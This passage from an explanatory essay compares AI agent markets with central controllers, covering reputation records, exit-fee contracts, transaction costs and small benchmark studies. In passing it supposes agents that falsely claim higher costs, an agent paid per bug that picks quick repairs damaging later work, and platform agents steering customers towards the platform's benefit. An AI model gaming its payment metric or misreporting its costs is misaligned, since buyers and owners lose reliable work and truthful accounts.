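A short window reacts quickly but is noisy. An agent with a steady 90% success rate has about a 13% chance of falling below 85% over any 20 tasks. Over 100 tasks, the chance is only 4%, but a window of that length would take about 29 tasks to reveal a drop from 95% to 60%. A platform could use a long window most of the time and switch to a short one after a monitoring test detects a likely change of model.

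The delay is much longer if the platform relies on complaints, as Yang and colleagues' system does, and buyers don't report every failure. If they report half of all failures, the agent's success rate appears to drop from 97.5% to 80%, and its lifetime average takes about 250 tasks to fall below 85%.

Agents that improve have the opposite problem. If an agent that succeeded in 60 of its first 100 tasks improves to a 95% success rate, it needs about 250 more tasks to bring its lifetime average up to 85%. Its owner may therefore want to re-register it under a new name, even with nothing to hide. But a platform that makes this easy also lets bad agents discard their records.

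Buyers can discourage owners from ruining an agent's reputation and starting again under a new name by paying newcomers less. If an agent without a record earns 2 less on each of its first 20 jobs, a new name costs it 40. An owner will then ruin its agent's reputation only if it gains more than 40. However, honest newcomers also lose this 40, which may keep good agents out. The alternative is to link each agent's record to an owner that buyers can identify. Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found, 15 belonged to people who had not clearly disclosed who they were, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the study appeared. An operator who hasn't disclosed their identity could reopen under another name without former customers realising.

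### When the tasks change instead

An agent's record can also become misleading when its mix of tasks changes, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose it succeeds at 95% of short programming tasks and 50% of long ones. If 90% of its work is short tasks, its overall success rate is 90.5%. If long tasks grow to 70% of the work, the rate falls to 63.5%. An identity check would not detect the problem, because the model hasn't changed.

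A shift in tasks can also expose an existing weakness. One of the endpoints sold as GPT-4o-mini seemed to be running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two models directly, Qwen scored 42.9% on difficult science questions and GPT-4o-mini 44.6%, so a buyer with such questions would hardly have noticed the substitution. On competition mathematics, Qwen scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini 14.4%. Longer tasks can also expose a weakness. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes how a gateway may silently drop part of a conversation that exceeds the gateway's limits. An agent that depends on such a gateway could do short jobs well but lose track of its instructions in a long one.

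Keeping a separate record for each type of task would show the difference between short and long programming tasks. But if an agent's last 100 tasks fall into ten types, each record contains only about ten results, making it even noisier than the 20-task window. The platform must also recognise new types of task when they appear.

### Contracts with a price for leaving

The theorem about deals between agents assumed that costs stay fixed. But an agent's costs may rise after it has accepted a job, for example because its model provider raises prices. A better-paid job may also come along, so the agent would give up more money by spending time on the old one.

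Suppose a buyer agrees to pay a contractor 10 for a task the contractor expects to do for 6. The contractor's cost then rises to 15, so it would lose 5 by doing the work. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, propose letting either side leave a contract by paying the other a fee they agreed on at the start. They call this a *levelled commitment contract*, because the size of the fee sets how firmly each side is committed. If the fee is 3, the contractor can leave and lose 3 instead of 5. If the buyer can then hire someone else for 11, it spends 11 − 3 = 8 instead of 10. Both sides are better off by 2 because an agent willing to work for 11 has replaced one whose cost was 15.

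An exit fee can also make a deal possible. If the contractor knew from the start that its cost was equally likely to be 6 or 15, it would expect to lose 0.50 on a binding contract at a price of 10, so it would refuse. With the exit fee, it would earn 4 half the time and lose 3 half the time, for an average profit of 0.50. The buyer would pay 10 or 8, an average of 9.

The two sides could instead write a contract that lists what happens in each possible situation. Sandholm and Lesser give three reasons why this often fails. The agents or their owners may not foresee every relevant event. Even if they do, there are soon too many combinations of events to manage. And if only the contractor can see its costs, it may falsely claim that they have risen. An exit fee avoids this last problem because nobody has to verify the reason for leaving.

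The right fee depends on what the buyer would lose if the contractor left. If a replacement costs 16 instead of 11, the contractor still leaves to save 2, but the buyer pays 13 instead of 10. Together they lose 1, because the original contractor would have spent only 15. A fee of 6 would have covered the buyer's extra cost and kept the contractor in place, but they have to choose the fee before they know what a replacement will cost. If the fee is close to zero, the buyer can't rely on the contractor, which could leave for any slightly better offer.

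The option to leave a contract also saves work before it begins. An agent can bid using a rough estimate of its costs and calculate them carefully only if it wins, so losing bidders don't have to make a detailed forecast. An agent can also take on a group of tasks before finding others to do some of them, and pay to leave if it can't find anyone.

An agent whose ability has fallen won't necessarily pay an exit fee to leave. If the contractor receives 10 whatever the quality of its work and still has a cost of 6, it earns 4 by staying, even if it now fails 40% of the time. If it instead receives 10 for success and pays 10 for failure, it expects to lose 4 by staying, so it would rather pay the fee of 3 and leave. The contract must therefore make failure expensive, which again requires someone to recognise the failure.

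### Waiting for the other side to leave

Agents may also stay in a contract that both would like to end. Suppose the contract price is 10, the contractor's cost has risen to 15, and the buyer has found someone who will do the task for 5. Either agent could save 2 by leaving and paying the other a fee of 3. But each may wait for the other to leave first, because it would then receive the fee instead of paying it.

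The contractor's results are as follows, assuming that the fees cancel out if both leave at once:

| | Buyer stays | Buyer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor stays | −5 | +3 |
| Contractor leaves | −3 | 0 |

If the contractor thinks the buyer is more than 40% likely to leave, it does better on average by staying. The same calculation applies to the buyer. In one equilibrium, each leaves with 40% probability, so both stay 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. When both stay, the contractor spends 15 on a task that someone else would have done for 5.

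Making the agents decide in turn can help. If the contractor decides first and knows about the buyer's offer of 5, it stays, and the buyer then leaves because it has nothing more to wait for. But if the contractor only suspects that the buyer has a better offer, it may stay in the hope of collecting the fee and then have to do the work.

Sandholm and Lesser prove that, even when agents hold out in this way, contracts with exit fees can give both sides a higher average payoff than binding contracts and can allow deals that no binding contract could. In their model, each side knows the probability of every outside offer that either side might receive. Agents in a new market may have to guess these probabilities, and one that overestimates the other's chance of a better offer will wait too long.

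## When does a market of agents do better than a single controller?

A controller with authority over both agents could have ended that standoff by giving the task to whoever would do it for 5. But it would have needed to know that the contractor's cost had risen to 15 and that the buyer had a cheaper offer, and each fact was known to only one of the agents. A controller may therefore know too little to assign work well, though agents in a market may use too many resources dealing with one another.

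### Hayek's case for prices

Hayek argued in 1945 that no single mind can gather all the knowledge an economy depends on and keep it up to date. Much of this knowledge is local, as the economics blog Knowledge Problem explains, and people cannot put all of it into words. Prices let others act on this knowledge without collecting it.

In the first section, the cheapest arrangement had A analysing the sales figures for 50, B translating the contract for 40 and C testing the program for 60. Suppose a database that A relies on raises its fees, so the analysis now costs A 85. In an auction with honest bids, A raises its bid, and each agent goes back to its own firm's job at a total cost of 170. Nobody else has to know about the fees. A controller using the old costs would keep the original assignment and spend 185.

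The controller could ask for new figures every day, but A would have little reason to look for a cheaper database. In a market, A can keep part of any saving it finds, so it has a reason to seek useful information as well as reveal it.

### Coase's case for authority

Managers in firms assign most work without holding an auction. Ronald Coase explained in 1937 that firms exist because using a market is itself expensive. Buyers and sellers have to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance (Shahidi, Rusak et al., *The Coasean Singularity?*, 2025). Economists call these expenses *transaction costs*. A firm does better to keep a task in-house when assigning it costs less than buying it.

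COALESCE, the outsourcing system described in the first section, includes such costs in each decision. For example, Bhatt and colleagues estimate the expected loss from relying on an outside agent as

task value × [1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)],

where the three probabilities are those of failure, a security breach and poor quality. If a task is worth 10 and the probabilities are 5%, 1% and 10%, the expected loss is about 1.54. Suppose the firm's own agent can do the task for 5 and an outside agent offers to do it for 3. If finding the outsider, agreeing on terms and checking the result cost another 0.80, the total is 5.34. The firm should do the work itself, even though the outsider's price is 40% lower.

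### Will agents make trading cheap?

Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could do much of this searching, negotiating and monitoring at very low cost, so firms might buy more of what they now do themselves. ARIA (2026), a British public research agency, goes further, saying that AI "is collapsing" transaction costs. In the example, cutting the transaction cost from 0.80 to 0.20 would lower the total cost of buying to 4.74, and the firm should then hire the outsider.

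But making messages easier to send doesn't reduce the expected loss of 1.54, and Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge that it can make a good contractor harder to find. Job applications have become so easy to write that many firms report receiving several times as many as before, which makes it harder to pick the right person. Agents that can bid with almost no effort could flood a task market in the same way, and the platform might have to charge for bids to discourage poor ones. Owners also have to check whether their own agents have served them well. Knowledge Problem argues that AI moves Hayek's problem into this relationship between agent and principal rather than solving it.

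Bidding also takes computation. In the *Agora* auction, every eligible agent reports its confidence on every task, so 50 agents and 200 tasks require 10,000 reports before any work begins. The workload of such an auction grows with the number of agents just as fast as a controller's, although Qi and colleagues object to controllers because of that growth. The auction's advantage is that agents can bid at the same time, and each has to consider only its own abilities.

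Cheaper coordination can also help firms grow. Hadfield and Koh note that agents within a firm can exchange information almost instantly, and that their designers may be able to remove any incentive to shirk. In one model they cite, falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms operating across many industries. AI therefore favours markets only if it lowers the cost of dealing with outsiders faster than the cost of managing a firm's own agents.

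### One model, a controller and a market

Krishnan, who co-wrote MarketBench, compared three arrangements in Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* (2026). He wrote 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. In the first arrangement, a strong model worked alone. In the second, a controller split each task among three workers, had the combined answer criticised and then revised it. In the third, a market, three models bid for each task, and a judge scored the winner's answer and updated the winner's reputation. If the answer was bad, another model could try.

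| Arrangement | Average score, out of 10 | Average on reasoning | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 7.2 | 5.1 | $1.69 |
| Controller with three workers | 6.7 | 5.2 | $5.33 |
| Market | 7.2 | 7.1 | $1.34 |

The controller did best on a task that involved tidying up existing code. The work divided cleanly because one worker could check the input, another could handle discounts and a third could assemble the result. Most of the other coding tasks required one consistent design, and the single model did better on those. The market often chose badly among its coders, and in 4 of its 15 coding runs no agent took the job.

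Fifteen tasks are too few to establish which arrangement is better, and Krishnan acknowledges that the sample is small. Over the whole test, the market led the controller by a total of about 7.5 points, less than the maximum score for a single task. On one probability problem, only the market ever found the right answer, and Krishnan says this problem accounts for much of the market's lead in reasoning.

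The difference in cost is less likely to be due to chance, but it partly reflects the controller's design. A controller that assigned each whole task to one worker would avoid the cost of splitting the task and combining the answers. It could also reassign a failed task to a different model, and Krishnan considers this kind of reassignment the market's main strength. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of bidding from the benefit of a second attempt.

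### Subcontracting and shared solutions

*Markets, Not Planners* and a poster, *Dispersed Knowledge, Decentralized Decisions* (Xiao Liu, Haoyang Li and colleagues, 2026), present a market in which agents can also hire one another. An agent that wins a job decides whether to do it alone or divide it and invite bids for the pieces. An agent that completes a task can publish its solution as a "patent" and charge others for using it.

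In the poster's simulation, this market had a higher success rate than a central planner, and the patents reduced total costs. But a single owner could let all its agents share their solutions for free. If the planner had no library of shared solutions, part of the market's lead may have come from reusing them. Patents are more useful among agents with different owners, who would otherwise have little reason to share what they have learnt.

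### The cost of finding good contractors

COALESCE cut costs by an average of 41.8% in 239 simulations, about twice the saving that Bhatt and colleagues measured on real tasks. The saving on real tasks almost disappeared when the agents never tried an option at random.

One possible reason is that, under the decision rule, the system hires an outsider only if the outsider scores well and the system's confidence in its own choice is high enough. That confidence depends partly on past results, so an agent with no record may never get the work it needs to build one. Random trials give such agents a record, but the buyer has to pay for the trials that fail.

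A large organisation has an advantage in searching for good agents because its controller can try a new agent once and use the result for every department, whereas separate buyers may each have to repeat the trial. Buyers can avoid this repetition by sharing their records, as long as they trust one another's reports.

### Learning when to bid

Bidding can also be useful when one owner runs all the agents. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, trained three small agents to make an iron pickaxe in Minecraft. One specialised in gathering wood, one in mining and one in crafting, and the highest bidder acted at each turn. To train the bids, they went back to a contested turn, let the runner-up act instead and compared the results. They then made the agent more likely to place whichever bid had led to the higher reward for the group.

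Agents trained to bid in an auction earned an average reward of 41.5 in 32 test worlds. The same agents earned 23.8 when they took turns, and the best of the other coordination methods reached 25.4. The auction earned only 27.2 when the agents used their bids from before training, so most of the advantage came from learning when to bid rather than from the auction itself.

The training also taught each agent to give way whenever another would do more for the group, which a separate owner might not want its agent to do. Since one developer trained all three agents, it could have used the same replays to train a controller, which might have done just as well. Xu and colleagues did not compare bidding with a controller trained this way.

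### Why not measure the agents?

An owner that can test all its agents may not need their bids. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes a system in which one model divides the work and a separate program matches the parts to agents. The program starts with the results of test questions and updates its choices as work comes in. Language models can also assign tasks well themselves, and *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2025) found that they do better when given explicit information about the workers' capabilities. The simulated auctions with 110 models showed that bidding beats a router only if the bidders have information that the router lacks.

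A market often does better when agents have different owners, because a single controller may not be able to find out what each agent can do. A law firm, for example, won't let a retailer's controller search the firm's files to find out which questions the firm's agent can answer. Even copies of one model become harder to compare once they have different tools, instructions and memories. Krishnan expects markets to become necessary when models keep learning as they work.

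Gemp and colleagues tested a simple form of divided knowledge with HotpotQA questions. Ten of the market's agents could each read only one paragraph, while the controller could see all ten titles from the start. The market still did as well as a controller on the same cheap model, but it cost much more because of its central assessor. A controller on the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91.2% correctly, about six percentage points more than the market, at nearly five times the cost.

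Hayek's argument is more convincing for knowledge of an agent's circumstances than for knowledge of its skill. An owner knows what it pays for computing, whether its agent is busy and which databases the agent can use. Agents know much less about their own skill, as MarketBench showed. A buyer may therefore do best to ask agents for their prices and availability but judge their skill from tests and past results.

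### The centre that remains

Most "decentralised" systems still have a centre. In the market with patents, a language model awards each job by weighing price against reputation. According to Gemp and colleagues, a single model also estimates the value of the work, while the bidders estimate only their own costs. *Holos* (2026), a design for very large groups of agents, has a "Dispatcher" that invites proposals, ranks them by capability, cost, past record and the user's constraints, and picks the winner. If the Dispatcher misjudges an agent's suitability, a good bid won't help that agent.

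Other centres only keep records or enforce rules. *Diagon* (2026) lets the hiring agent choose the worker, but its market records every payment and regularly replaces the poorest agent. COALESCE lets agents find one another without a central directory, though they can fall back on central registries and reputation services. A centre of this kind needs far less information than a controller, because it doesn't have to decide which agent should do each task.

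The platform that runs a market can still have a great deal of power. It can make it hard for agents to leave if it owns their reputation records, and it may run agents of its own. Shahidi and colleagues warn that these agents may steer customers towards whatever benefits the platform. A bidder also can't easily tell whether it lost on price or because the platform preferred another agent.

Without a central record, agents could cheat and return under new names. Hadfield and Koh note that agents still have no identification and registration system like those that let people and firms make enforceable contracts. They add that permanent records may lead buyers to crowd towards a few agents with long, favourable histories. Erasing old results could give newcomers a better chance, but someone would have to decide when to do it.

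### Choosing an arrangement

A single controller is usually better when one owner runs a few agents and can test them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one for well-defined work and teams of three to five agents. The controller's decisions are easy to inspect, but the whole team stops if it fails, and a larger team may send it more text than it can handle.

A controller also has an advantage when one agent's work affects the others in ways that prices don't reflect. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) makes this point about public goods and environmental damage, but it also applies to shared code. An agent paid for each bug it fixes may choose quick repairs that make everyone's later work harder. A controller responsible for the whole program has a reason to prevent this. If the work can't be divided cleanly, one capable model working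 alone may do better than a controller or a market.

Markets are more useful when agents have different owners, their costs change often and several of them can do each job. The buyer must also be able to recognise a bad result, so that it can refuse to pay and let another agent try. Each contract has to be large enough for its savings to cover the cost of arranging it. If inviting bids and checking the work cost 0.50 per contract, and the best bidder saves 0.08 per document, a contract has to cover at least seven documents. Diagon's contracts each covered ten units of work for the same reason.

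A firm can also combine the two by having its controller assign routine work to its own agents and invite outside bids when those agents are busy or lack the necessary data. The firm should hire an outsider only if the price, the transaction costs and the expected loss from bad work total less than the cost of doing the job in-house.
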